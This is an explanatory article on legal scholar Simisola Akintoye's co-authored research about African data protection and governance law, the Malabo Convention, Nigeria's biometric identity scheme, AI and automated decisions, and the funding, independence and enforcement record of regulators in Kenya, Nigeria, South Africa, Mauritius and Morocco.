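# Simisola Akintoye on African Legal Frameworks for AI and Data Protection

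## Akintoye's work and the legal background

Simisola Akintoye is a legal scholar at Northumbria University in England who writes on data protection, data governance and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. She and her co-authors argue that African countries need data protection law, which governs how organisations collect, use, share and keep information about people. They also argue that this law covers too little, because it leaves out the other data that businesses, governments and AI systems depend on. They found that the public bodies enforcing it lack money, technical skill and, in most cases, independence from government. They argue that rules for AI in Africa should draw on African values, which existing statutes and the international debate on AI ethics largely ignore.

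Akintoye was data protection officer of the Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded neuroscience programme. A data protection officer checks from inside an organisation that it handles personal data lawfully, here under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on which many African legislatures have modelled their own. *Responsible AI in Africa* (Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye, 2023) also lists her as the project's lead for compliance and data governance, a senior lecturer in law at De Montfort University in Leicester, and co-chair of a group there on AI policy in Africa. Northumbria University now lists her as an associate professor in its law school.

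### The works and their authors

The central text is *Responsible Data Governance in Africa* (Eke, Ochang and colleagues, 2022), a white paper that the Centre for the Study of the Economies of Africa published in September 2022 with funding from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The team studied Nigeria, Morocco, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa to find out which data governance institutions each country lacked and what existing regulators needed to do their work. They used desk research, focus groups and analysis of legal texts. Their desk research found no Moroccan or Mauritian institution doing research on data governance, but they acknowledged that one may exist without being visible online. The white paper lists Damian Eke, a philosopher who specialises in computer ethics, as lead author and Akintoye as one of nine contributors, but does not record who wrote which part.

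Much of the same team had studied Nigeria's electronic identity scheme two months earlier. In *Nigeria’s Digital Identification (ID) Management Program*, Eke, Oloyede and colleagues (2022) asked which of the scheme's ethical, legal and cultural effects most worried Nigerians. At least thirteen federal agencies were issuing some form of identification, and the government wanted to join their records in one central system holding fingerprints, iris scans and facial images. Past schemes gave people reason to worry. In 2001 the French company Sagem won a contract to produce 70 million identity cards. It made about 37 million before the project ended in a bribery scandal, and the team found no evidence that anyone had destroyed the data. When the article appeared, Nigeria had a data protection bill but no statute. It passed an act in 2023.

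Akintoye was the fourth of four authors on the third 2022 work, a paper for the IST-Africa technology conference titled *Responsible AI, SDGs, and AI Governance in Africa*. Wakunuma, Ogoh and colleagues (2022) used two public sources that track national AI policy, the AI Policy Observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Oxford AI Readiness Index. They found that African countries had fallen behind others in the Global South in building structures to govern AI. They connect this lag with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), since governments expect AI to help meet them. The comparison describes early 2022, and a published policy is only weak evidence of what a government enforces.

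Akintoye extends the argument from data to AI in two books she co-edited. She edited the first, *Responsible AI in Africa*, with Eke and Kutoma Wakunuma, an information systems scholar at De Montfort. In their introduction, they define responsible AI as AI that complies with the law, is ethically sound and is acceptable in the culture where people use it. Akintoye wrote another chapter with Wakunuma and Favour Borokini, a technology policy researcher, on the chatbots of Nigerian commercial banks. Most of these chatbots have names, voices or images that make them appear female. Akintoye was also one of the four editors of *Trustworthy AI* (Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, 2025), a second collection of African perspectives. She co-wrote its introduction and its last chapter, on decoloniality, the effort to identify and undo power relations and ways of thinking that outlast colonial rule.

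As a co-author of the white paper, Akintoye can fairly be said to support its findings and recommendations, though she may not have originated them. In August 2022, a month before the white paper came out, Eke (2022) set out much the same classification of institutions under his name alone in *Shaping Responsible Data Governance Institutions in Africa*, which suggests that this part of the framework is his. The order of names is a poor guide to anyone's share of the work. The published article on Nigeria's identity scheme lists Akintoye last of eight authors, while the list of her research at De Montfort University puts her second. The chapters in the edited books are weaker evidence of her views, because an editor can think a chapter worth printing without agreeing with it. For example, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument in *Responsible AI in Africa* for AI ethics that adapts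 as the technology changes is evidence only of Ruttkamp-Bloem's views.

Akintoye does not appear to have published anything on African data law, or on the African Union's data protection treaty, under her name alone. Every item on De Montfort University's list of her recent research has at least one co-author. Her name comes first on two of them. One, from 2021, concerns attitudes to the British COVID-19 contact-tracing app among Black, Asian and minority ethnic people in Leicester. The other, written with A. Joshua in 2019, evaluates the rule of law as a precondition for the right to development in Africa, which the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights grants to peoples as well as individuals. In 2020 she joined Stephen Rainey and four others to examine whether European data protection regulation is sufficient for neurotechnology (devices that record or influence brain activity).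 That article is not about Africa, but it considers whether the GDPR's rules about personal data are enough when the technology changes, as the white paper later did for African statutes.

### Data protection and data governance

Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses ten years of account records to train a credit-scoring model, which estimates from past repayments how likely a new applicant is to repay a loan. The names, balances and payment histories are personal data because they relate to people the bank can identify. Deleting the names may not change this if the remaining details still single out one customer. Each customer is a data subject. The bank is the controller because it decides why and how to use the records. If it hires a software company to train the model according to its instructions, that company is a processor.

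Data protection law governs what the bank may do with these records. Customers gave the bank their details to open accounts and make payments. Training a model is a different purpose, so the bank needs a legal basis for it. The bank must also keep the records secure and answer customers who ask what it holds about them. Customers who think the bank has broken the rules can complain to the data protection authority ("the regulator"), the public body that supervises and enforces the statute. In Kenya this is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. The regulator also supervises ministries and state agencies, so its independence is a major concern in the white paper, where Eke and colleagues point out that the Nigerian government collects more personal data than most large corporations do.

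Suppose the model rejects an application and no employee looks at the case. This is automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes a decision about a person without human involvement. Many data protection statutes restrict it, so they apply to AI even in countries with no AI law. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Data Protection and Privacy* draws this connection. It was published by CIPESA, a research and advocacy organisation for technology policy in East and Southern Africa. These restrictions apply only when the system makes a decision about somebody, and the bank might avoid them by having a loan officer approve each result. How carefully the officer would have to review a case for the decision to count as human depends on the statute's wording and the regulator's interpretation.

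Data governance is a wider idea. In the white paper, Eke and colleagues define it as the framework of people, processes and technology that an organisation uses to handle data responsibly, from collection to deletion, so that stakeholders benefit and the organisation meets its legal and ethical duties. In the bank, "people" would include an employee responsible for the quality of the records, "processes" a rule on who may see them and when to delete them, and "technology" the systems that keep them secure and log every change. The definition also covers data that isn't about an identifiable person. They mention animal and technical data, and much of the data they want governed, such as environmental, transport and agricultural data, need not identify anyone.

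If the bank lends to farmers and its model uses wrong rainfall figures for one district, it may turn down farmers there who would have repaid. Data protection law covers the farmers' records and the scores the model gives them. It does not cover the rainfall figures, because these are not about any person, so no regulator under that law is responsible for checking them. Data governance in the white paper's sense would cover the rainfall figures too.

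It would also include making data available, which is mostly not an aim of data protection law. The authors want more institutions, such as data centres and public repositories, that make data "FAIR" (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). These are one of five kinds of institution they say a country needs. The other four make the rules, monitor compliance, produce research to inform the rules, or apply the rules to their own data. A personal data regulator does only part of this work, mainly monitoring.

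A definition of data governance that covers security, data quality, ethics, access and the sharing of benefits is difficult to turn into a statute, and Eke and colleagues concede that the term has different meanings in business, research and public service. Their main foreign model, the EU's Data Governance Act, deals chiefly with the sharing and reuse of data and does not attempt to regulate data as a whole. Their finding that the five countries had no law on data governance as a whole therefore depends partly on how broadly they define the term. Their narrower observation, that a statute on personal data leaves other data without rules or a supervisor, does not depend on the definition and seems stronger.

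### How an African Union treaty comes to bind a state

African data law has both national and continental layers. The African Union, which has 55 member states, cannot legislate on data protection for its members as the EU can. The GDPR applied in every EU member state on the same day, without national parliaments having to adopt it first. The African Union's main instrument in the field is the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, a treaty that each state can choose whether to join.

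A state joins a treaty in several steps. The member states first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not oblige anyone to follow it. A state may then sign, which usually signals that it intends to join. It becomes a party when it ratifies, by completing its own constitutional procedure and depositing a formal document of consent with the African Union. A state that did not sign can accede instead, with the same legal effect. The treaty must also enter into force. The Malabo Convention needed fifteen ratifications for that, and until then even the states that had ratified it had no duties under it.

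The African Union (2014) adopted the Malabo Convention on 27 June 2014, but it took nine years to enter into force. In February 2022, Babalola (2022) wrote in *Data Protection Legal Regime and Data Governance in Africa* that the convention was not in effect and that the continent had no central law comparable to the GDPR. The white paper listed the convention among Africa's continental instruments seven months later, when it was not yet binding on any state. Mauritania's ratification brought it into force, according to Diallo (2024) in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*. Al Tamimi & Company's *Africa Takes Strides in Data Protection* gives the number of ratifying states in May 2023 as fifteen, and the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria (2024), dates the entry into force to June 2023.

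The convention's entry into force bound only 15 of 55 states. Kenya, for example, has had a data protection statute since 2019, but its Cabinet did not approve accession to the convention until September 2025. Otieno (2025) commented on the decision that month in *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance*. Cabinet approval is a domestic step, and Kenya takes on the treaty's obligations only once it has deposited its instrument of accession.

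The Malabo Convention places obligations on states, not on companies such as a bank in Nairobi. It requires its parties to create legal frameworks for protecting personal data, so a customer with a complaint will normally rely on the national statute and go to the national regulator. In some countries, including Nigeria, courts cannot apply a ratified treaty until the legislature has enacted it as domestic law. Residents of a state bound by the convention may therefore have no rule they can use against a company. A state can also give its residents a full statute without joining the convention, as Kenya did in 2019.

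## What the statutes and the Malabo Convention cover

### Legislation in five countries

For the 2022 white paper, Eke and colleagues looked for the same five kinds of institution in each of five countries, beginning with the bodies that make rules about data and the rules they had made. They based their account of the legislation on desk research and legal analysis, so readers can check it against the published texts. The focus groups are harder to assess because Eke and colleagues do not report how many people took part. They also do not explain why they chose these five countries, four of which already had a data protection statute.

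Nigeria was the exception because it had no full data protection statute, and several bills to create one had failed. Its National Information Technology Development Agency had issued a Data Protection Regulation in 2019, which ranks below an act of parliament, and separate rules applied in sectors such as telecommunications and credit reporting. Eke and colleagues thought this left Nigeria with no common approach across sectors.

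The table shows the main laws they identified. Its last column adds later developments, mostly from *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a survey of seven countries by the privacy research organisation Future of Privacy Forum, and from the African Union's (2024) list of states that have signed or ratified the Malabo Convention.

| Country | Main law on personal data in 2022 | Other rules on data | Later developments |
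|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Law 09-08 of 2009 and its implementing decree | None, according to the white paper | Had neither signed nor ratified the Malabo Convention by July 2024 |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), 2013 | Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000 | Signed the convention in February 2023; proposals for a separate AI law |
| Mauritius | Data Protection Act, 2017, which replaced an act of 2004 | Open data policy, 2016; data sharing policy | Plans to reform the law and seek EU recognition of its standard of protection |
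| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019, and three sets of regulations from 2021 | Sector laws on health, payments and telecommunications | Talks on amending the act after a parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin, which scans people's irises |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Regulation, 2019; no statute | Freedom of information act; sector rules | Data Protection Act, 2023; implementation directive, 2025; signed the convention in January 2024 |

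Most African countries now have a statute on personal data. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a tracker by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists 44 that had one by April 2026.

### The argument for data governance laws

Because these statutes apply only to personal data, Eke and colleagues infer that the law leaves all other data ungoverned, that it does not cover data quality, integrity or usability, and that no agency is responsible for monitoring that other data. They conclude that African countries need data governance laws as well as data protection laws. The new laws, they say, should mainly make more data available for reuse. They would prefer one regulation for the whole continent to a separate law in each country, and they warn against protectionist rules that restrict data to one jurisdiction.

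The authors are right about the scope of the statutes but overstate the gap. Data protection laws commonly require organisations to keep personal data accurate and secure, so they do regulate the quality and integrity of that data. Other laws apply to non-personal data. South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act, which the authors themselves list, gives people a right to information held by public and private bodies, even if it isn't about a person.

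It is also unclear whether filling the rest of the gap requires a new statute. Mauritius has made some progress without one. Its technology ministry adopted an open data policy in 2016 on how departments should manage and publish government data, and monitors compliance. The government also developed a data sharing policy to make its computer systems work together, and it runs an open data portal and a platform for maps and other geospatial data. Kenya and Morocco have open data portals too. A government can usually adopt a policy faster than a parliament can pass an act, and for data the state already holds, an instruction to its own departments may be enough.

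An open data policy gives a city no right to data held by private companies. For example, a mobile operator may know how many phones move between two districts each hour. These totals may identify nobody, and they would help the city plan its bus routes, but the city would have to ask for them or offer to pay. A policy is also easy to withdraw, and a farmer who relied on published rainfall records would probably have no claim if the ministry stopped publishing them. A statute could create enforceable rights in both situations, but only if it did so expressly. The EU's Data Governance Act, for example, mostly sets conditions for voluntary sharing. The case for legislation therefore seems stronger for privately held data than for government data.

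A continental regulation would be harder still, because the African Union cannot legislate for its members and a binding instrument would have to be another treaty. The Union's Data Policy Framework does not bind any state. The Union endorsed it in 2022 as a blueprint for data systems that work across borders, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*.

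### The Malabo Convention and the regional instruments

The white paper contains very little on the existing treaty, the Malabo Convention. Eke and colleagues list it among continental instruments and otherwise mention it only alongside two regional texts, the 2010 Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and the 2013 Model Law on Data Protection of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). They welcome these instruments but object that their focus "remains on data protection which is only a part of data governance". They do not analyse the convention's provisions or discuss its ratification. Their objection also does not fully fit the convention, because two of its three main chapters cover electronic transactions and cybersecurity.

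The ECOWAS act partly mirrored the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and made consent the main legal basis for using personal data, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. The SADC text is a template that legislatures may copy or ignore. The Future of Privacy Forum considers that regional communities have historically had little influence on national laws.

The African Union's Malabo Convention requires each party to have a legal framework for personal data that applies to the state as well as to companies, although other laws may make exceptions for security and criminal prosecution. Each party must also set up an independent regulator. Organisations need a person's consent to process their data unless they have another ground, such as a legal obligation, a contract or a task in the public interest. They must collect data for specific purposes, keep it accurate and secure,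 and delete it when they no longer need it. People have the right to see their data, to have errors corrected and to object on legitimate grounds.

The convention also relies heavily on advance checks. An organisation must declare most uses of personal data to the regulator beforehand. It needs the regulator's authorisation to process biometric or genetic data, use national identification numbers or link separate files. Diallo finds this cumbersome now that organisations run so many data systems, and would prefer to hold them accountable and check afterwards.

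The convention addresses automated decisions in a single paragraph of its article on sensitive data. The paragraph bars decisions that have legal or similarly substantial effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of that person. Ghana has ratified the convention, so a bank there should not be able to refuse a loan on a model's score alone. The paragraph lists no exceptions, which makes it stricter on paper than the GDPR, under which companies may make such decisions with explicit consent or where a contract requires them. But the paragraph gives the loan applicant no right to an explanation or human review. The Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026), a page from a campaign for ratification, concedes that the treaty does not require algorithms to be transparent. Diallo considers AI governance to be outside the treaty's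 present scope.

According to the African Union list, sixteen states had ratified the convention by July 2024, and another thirteen had signed without ratifying. Of the white paper's five countries, only Mauritius had ratified it. Egypt, Ethiopia and Algeria had not signed. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gives sixteen ratifications in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort gives twenty for 2026 but does not name the states, so the lower figure is better documented.

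Ratification was slow. Senegal deposited the first instrument in August 2016, two years after adoption, and only six states had done so by the end of 2019. Diallo blames the lack of any body to promote ratification. The experts who drafted the treaty had proposed one, linked to ECOWAS because its members already had similar laws. Chatham House attributes the delay to the treaty's structure, because African governments have generally passed separate laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and a state that objects to one chapter of the convention cannot ratify any of it. The two explanations are compatible, but neither source checks its explanation against the countries that did ratify.

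States have meanwhile passed data protection laws without joining the convention. CIPIT's *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* credits the convention with pushing Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa to create data protection rules. This is doubtful for at least Ghana and South Africa, which passed their statutes in 2012 and 2013, before the African Union adopted the convention.

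### Nigeria's digital identity programme

Nigeria's identity scheme is a useful test because the state was building a very large biometric database without a data protection statute. The National Identity Management Commission gives each legal resident a number that links all of that person's records in the database. The accompanying card was meant to work for payments and travel, and some proposals would have extended it to health care, pensions, voting and tax. Owolabi reports that the commission had issued 121 million numbers by 30 June 2025.

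Some relevant rules did exist, as Eke and colleagues set out in their study of the scheme. The constitution protects privacy, and a court had recognised data protection as part of that right in a case against the identity commission. The commission's founding act criminalised unlawful access to its database. The 2019 regulation required public and private bodies to keep personal data secure. Eke and colleagues complained that agencies largely failed to enforce the sector laws and that it was unclear which regulator was responsible for what.

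To find out what worried Nigerians, the team first sent open questions to 38 specialists in law, policy, technology and data ethics. Twenty replied. They excluded people from industry, since many companies were working with the commission. From the answers they drew up ten concerns, which they put into an online questionnaire that 305 people completed. Of the 274 who had enrolled in the scheme, 182 did not trust the government to use their data responsibly. Only these 182 and the people who had not enrolled went on to choose from the list of concerns:

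| Concern | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Privacy and security of data | 75.6% |
| Human rights abuses | 54.9% |
| Discrimination or exclusion | 54.5% |
| Lack of effective data protection regulation | 53.1% |
| Irresponsible sharing by officials | 49.3% |
| Data theft | 47.4% |
| State surveillance | 44.6% |
| Commercial use of the data | 41.8% |
| Lack of informed consent | 38.5% |
| Role of international technology companies | 25.8% |

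These percentages are consistent with a base of 213 people, nearly all of whom had already said they distrusted the government, so they do not represent Nigerians in general. The team recruited the 305 respondents through social media, and more than two thirds were graduates. The specialists had also chosen the answer options in advance. The ranking is reasonable evidence of what worries educated sceptics who are online, but not of what worries rural Nigerians without internet access.

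Events supported some of the concerns. In August 2020 the commission released a mobile app that showed users the personal information of random citizens, and withdrew it two days later. It had carried out a privacy impact assessment in 2009, but the paper found no public evidence of a new one after the technology changed. Another concern was that the commission had renewed a contract in 2017 with IDEMIA, the successor to the French company at the centre of the earlier bribery scandal. The main social concern was exclusion, since an elderly person with faded fingerprints might fail the biometric check and lose a pension.

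The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 gave Nigeria the data protection statute it had lacked. It applies across sectors and created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission to enforce it. It treats biometric data used for identification as sensitive and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2025 the commission issued a General Application and Implementation Directive, which replaced the 2019 regulation and gives organisations more detailed instructions for complying with the act. Legislators have since proposed amendments. One bill would require social media companies to open offices in Nigeria, which civil society groups say goes beyond the purpose of a data protection law. Another would require app developers to register with the commission and assess the risks of their data use every year.

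These changes address the study's concerns about security, data sharing and weak regulation better than its other concerns. One of those is that Nigerians must enrol without properly understanding or agreeing to what happens to their data. But data protection laws generally let a public body process data without consent to carry out a legal duty, so the new act does not give residents a right to refuse. The act also exempts much national security and police work from many of its duties, which limits its use against surveillance. And a pensioner with unreadable fingerprints mainly needs another way to prove who she is, which is a matter for identity and pension rules.

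### Using data protection law to regulate AI

By 2026 several governments were widening data protection law to cover AI, which is the best reply to the claim that such law is too narrow. Angola has gone furthest. In March 2025 its regulator opened a consultation on revising its 2011 statute. Under the draft, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, a lender would need consent to process credit data and would have to explain the algorithm and criteria behind its decision. People could ask for an explanation of an AI system's output, challenge that output and demand that a human take part. Organisations would have to manage their data in ways that prevent discrimination. The draft also restricts decisions based on "semi-automated" processing, so a bank could not avoid the rule by having a loan officer approve every score. The bank could still rely on exceptions for explicit consent and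 for decisions necessary to a contract.

Ghana published a bill in October 2025 that would apply to any technology that processes personal data. The bill would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight, whereas the 2012 act only required organisations to notify people of such decisions.

The practical argument for this approach is that the statutes and regulators already exist, while AI laws take years to write. Kenya's AI bill reached the Senate only in February 2026, according to TechCabal. Binding rules on AI are also less common in the Global South, where they account for 22% of the policy areas covered by active frameworks, against 58% in the North, according to a comparison of 135 countries in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Paul Plantinga and co-authors, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence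 in Africa* (2024), argue for wider use of existing regulatory powers, including those outside data protection. For example, a banking supervisor may already be able to make a bank test its credit model, whatever data the model uses.

Data protection law can govern the collection of personal data to train an AI system, the details a person enters when using it, and any score or prediction it produces about an identifiable person. It can also give that person rights over the resulting decision. A case reported by TechCabal shows the limits of those rights. An audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa found that one large Nigerian lender approved 23% fewer loans for women, although women had the better repayment record. A woman the lender turned down could use a right to an explanation to learn why her own application failed, but not to learn that the lender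 was treating women as a group worse than men. Detecting that would require comparing the results for thousands of applicants, so Angola's proposed duty to prevent discrimination matters more here than the individual rights.

Other systems fall almost entirely outside the law. Suppose a company trains a model on photographs of cassava leaves to tell farmers which plants are diseased. If the photographs cover only one region's varieties, the model's results may be wrong elsewhere and farmers may lose their crops. A data protection regulator would have no grounds to intervene, because the photographs don't identify anyone and the model isn't used to make decisions about people. Consumer or agricultural law might help if it were enforced.

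The revisions could work against one aim of the white paper by Eke and colleagues, which is to make data easier to find and reuse. Angola's draft would make it a crime to scrape or copy personal data without legal authority or consent, whatever the purpose, and Ghana's bill would make personal data the property of the person it describes. Both could protect people from companies that take their data without asking, but they could also make it harder for a local developer to assemble training data in Twi or Kimbundu, since recordings and messages in those languages usually come from identifiable people.

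## Whether regulators can enforce the law

### From complaint to fine

Enforcement usually begins with a complaint, although regulators can also inspect organisations and open investigations on their own initiative. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) describes a Kenyan example. Between late September and early November 2023, six people complained to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner about Mulla Pride, a digital lender that had repeatedly called and texted them to demand repayment of other people's loans. The office combined the complaints and considered whether the lender had told these people it was using their contact details, whether it had broken the law and whether it owed them a remedy. It found the lender liable, issued an enforcement notice and fined it 2,975,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly US$20,000.

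An enforcement notice requires an organisation to correct a breach by a deadline, and a penalty notice requires it to pay a fine. The organisation can challenge either in court.

A case can stall at any of these steps. People who don't know their rights never complain, and Juma and Faturoti consider awareness low in both countries, especially in rural areas. The regulator also needs staff to sort complaints. Kenya's office received more than 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, over half of them about digital lenders. Investigators need technical skill too. In one Nigerian case, a borrower complained that a lender had got into his phone and sent out confidential information to humiliate him. The firm denied lending money or having any connection with the phone numbers involved, so an investigator would have had to trace them.

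Investigations can also take too long. Kenya's office has 90 days to resolve a complaint. Nigeria's commission must decide within 45 days of a "pre-action conference" with the parties, but has no deadline for holding the conference. South Africa's Information Regulator took about two years to issue an enforcement notice to the credit bureau TransUnion over a breach that came to light in March 2022, according to Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025) in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*. They point out that a company may keep profiting from a violation in the meantime, and name only Malawi, Nigeria and Somalia as countries that can make it account for those profits.

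### The five regulators in 2022

In the 2022 white paper, Eke and colleagues assessed the five regulators on people, processes and technology. "People" covered the staff's skills and their freedom from government influence. The table gives the main findings on people, along with what the regulators had reported about money.

| Regulator | Relation to government | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: National Information Technology Development Agency, then a Data Protection Bureau from 2022 | The agency was under the communications ministry; the government set up the bureau without a statute | Strong in computing, weak in law and ethics; too few skilled staff to cover the country |
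| Kenya: Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Must consult the Cabinet Secretary (the minister) when setting up its directorates; parliament sets its budget | Trained staff in inspections; the commissioner publicly asked for more money |
| Mauritius: Data Protection Office | Independent in one passage, under a ministry in another | 70 decisions; too little money to hire staff or bring in police officers for prosecutions |
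| Morocco: National Control Commission for the Protection of Personal Data | Independence "debatable" | Frequent training in 2013 and 2014, then less and less, and none since early 2019 |
| South Africa: Information Regulator | Subject only to the constitution and the law | Mostly legal expertise; reported in 2019/20 that it could not afford to carry out its full mandate |

Eke and colleagues do not say how long the Mauritian office took to make its 70 decisions or how many complaints it received, so the number does not show whether it was keeping up with complaints. Training sessions are also only a rough indication of what Morocco's staff could do.

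The second measure, processes, covered how regulators make policy, monitor compliance and assess risks. Only Nigeria and South Africa involved outsiders in making policy. Nigeria's agency, for example, published three drafts of its implementation framework for comment. It was the only one of the five with any public information on how it evaluated its own work.

That information included a July 2020 survey in which 74% of respondents said that Nigeria's Data Protection Regulation met the country's needs, and 72% said that the agency had given industry the support it needed. The survey put public awareness at 54%. This is weak evidence because the agency was asking about its own rules, and some respondents may have been companies it could punish. Several questions were about help with compliance and the effect on a respondent's business, which suggests that many of the answers came from companies.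 Eke and colleagues don't report how many people responded or how the agency recruited them. Even if respondents answered honestly, the 74% figure would measure approval of the regulation, not whether anyone enforced it.

Under technology, a category that included funding, Eke and colleagues looked for plans to deal with AI, big data and online tracking. They found no clear plans at any of the five regulators, but could not tell whether lack of money was the reason. In the focus groups, the regulators' representatives were reluctant to explain how their offices were funded, though they agreed that they needed more money. The only funding figure Eke and colleagues could find was 5.5 million rupees (roughly US$125,000) for Mauritius. Language barriers prevented them from getting a figure for Morocco.

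Regulators have an obvious reason to say they are underfunded, but the claim is credible for Mauritius, whose office named specific things it could not pay for. It is fairly credible for South Africa, whose regulator made it in an annual report. For Morocco, there is almost no evidence for or against it.

### Independence from government

Eke and colleagues consider the regulator's lack of independence the main weakness because the state itself collects a lot of personal data. They give no figures and make the claim only about Nigeria, but it is plausible for any state that keeps tax, health and identity records. If Nigeria's identity commission exposed people's records again, as its app did in 2020, a regulator under a minister would have to investigate another part of the same government.

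The argument is sound, but the evidence that most of the five regulators lacked independence is weak. Nigeria's regulator is the one clear example. Kenya's must consult the Cabinet Secretary about the office's internal structure, but this does not obviously allow the minister to stop an investigation. The authors give no grounds for calling Morocco's independence debatable. They describe South Africa's regulator as independent, and contradict themselves about Mauritius. They may have meant that an office can be part of a ministry for administrative purposes and still decide cases freely, but they do not say so.

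Juma and Faturoti compared Nigeria's and Kenya's statutes, institutions and enforcement records, but warned that both regulators were too young for a full assessment. They read both countries' acts as letting the minister issue directives that the regulator must follow. Nigeria's commission also depends on money from other sectoral regulators, and its head is subordinate to a governing council. Kenya's parliament funds its office directly. They conclude that Kenya's office has relatively high autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their concern about ministerial directives unless ministers rarely use them.

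Kenya's rules for appointing its data protection commissioner offer some protection from presidential pressure. The first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, left in November 2026 after a non-renewable six-year term, according to Capital FM's *PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). A commissioner who can't have a second term has less reason to please the president. The Public Service Commission received 152 applications and interviewed candidates from a shortlist of 13, according to allAfrica's *President Ruto Nominates Lydia Chelagat As Next Data Commissioner* (2026). The president then nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei on the commission's recommendation, and parliament approved her.

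Raji and colleagues examined 20 data protection laws available in English as of March 2024, including those of every country in the white paper except Morocco. Sixteen of the laws set up a new regulator. The other four, in Rwanda, Eswatini, Malawi and Zimbabwe, gave the job to an existing body. Three researchers coded each law separately. Their agreement was at first only fair, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.77 after they discussed their differences and decided to count only explicit provisions. The study covers the text of the laws, not whether any regulator is independent in practice, so it cannot confirm or refute the white paper on that point.

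Two fines from 2023 are better evidence. South Africa's regulator fined the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development about US$279,000. Eswatini's regulator, which is part of the communications commission, fined the country's motor vehicle accident fund 150,000 emalangeni. Regulators can therefore act against public bodies, and Eswatini's did so without being a separate agency. Enforcing the law against a police force or an intelligence service would be harder.

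### Sanctions and fines since 2022

On paper, regulators have considerable powers. Raji and colleagues found that all 20 laws provide for fines and criminal penalties, and that 17 clearly allow the regulator to impose sanctions itself. Thirteen let victims sue for compensation, which gives them another option if the regulator does nothing. But none of the 20 provides for class actions, so each victim may have to sue alone. The researchers found no right to sue in the Mauritian act, so victims there depend more heavily on the regulator, which reported being short of staff and needs the public prosecutor's permission to prosecute.

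The table lists penalties that Raji and colleagues or Juma and Faturoti report.

| Year | Who imposed the penalty | On whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kenya's data protection office | Oppo, a phone maker | 5 million shillings |
| 2023 | Kenya's data protection office | All organisations it fined that year | About US$124,700 in total |
| 2023 | Nigeria's data protection commission | Banks and other institutions | More than 350 million naira in total |
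| 2023 | Angola's data protection agency | Africell, a mobile operator | US$150,000 |
| 2023 | South Africa's Information Regulator | Department of Justice | About US$279,000 |
| 2024 | Nigeria's consumer protection authority | Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp | US$220 million |

Kenya's fines are small because the act limits them to 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of 100 million shillings can be fined up to 1 million, or 1%, while a bank with a turnover of 10 billion can be fined only up to 5 million, or 0.05%. Juma and Faturoti worry that a large company could treat such fines as an operating cost. They suggest that the limit may be meant to protect small businesses, but the percentage already does that, and the 5 million ceiling helps only companies with a turnover above 500 million. In Nigeria, the limit for organisations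 "of major importance" is 10 million naira or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher, so large companies can face larger fines.

The fine on Meta was far larger than any other. The consumer authority imposed it, under consumer law as well as data law, so it is poor evidence of a strong data regulator, but it does support Plantinga and co-authors' argument for using powers outside data protection. Meta lost its first appeal and was negotiating a settlement in September 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026), so Nigeria may collect less than the full fine.

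Regulators have become much more active since the white paper, and its description of regulators that rarely enforce the law is out of date, at least for Kenya. Kenya's office made over 110 decisions in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026). The firm also reports in *The Year of the Teeth* (2025) that African regulators obtained convictions that year. Raji and colleagues had come across no criminal prosecutions under the 20 laws they studied.

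Its findings on skills and compliance have held up better. Kassait said as she left office that limited local technical capacity still weakened Kenya in negotiations with global technology companies, as allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports. In Nigeria, the head of the data protection commission said in October 2026 that audit filings and registrations for the year were below 5% of the expected level, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level* (2026). He had little reason to exaggerate the problem, unless he wanted more money or powers. If the figure is even roughly right, most organisations that should report to the commission do not, despite a few large fines.

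### The white paper's recommendations

Eke and colleagues recommended that governments pass data governance laws, preferably one for all of Africa, make regulators independent and fund them properly, involve the public, and build African values into the rules. They said companies should create data repositories, appoint people responsible for data governance and do more than the law requires. They also recommended that universities teach data governance and data ethics and publish research on them, and that citizens learn their rights and hold organisations to account.

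The proposal for an Africa-wide law has made little progress. The African Union's Data Policy Framework is not binding, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds that most legal reforms still apply only within individual countries, although ECOWAS is revising its 2010 act.

Nigeria has met part of the white paper's recommendation on independence. Its 2023 act gave the regulator a basis in statute, which the 2022 bureau had lacked, but kept the minister's power to issue directives. Bills for such an act predate the white paper, so the paper may not have influenced it.

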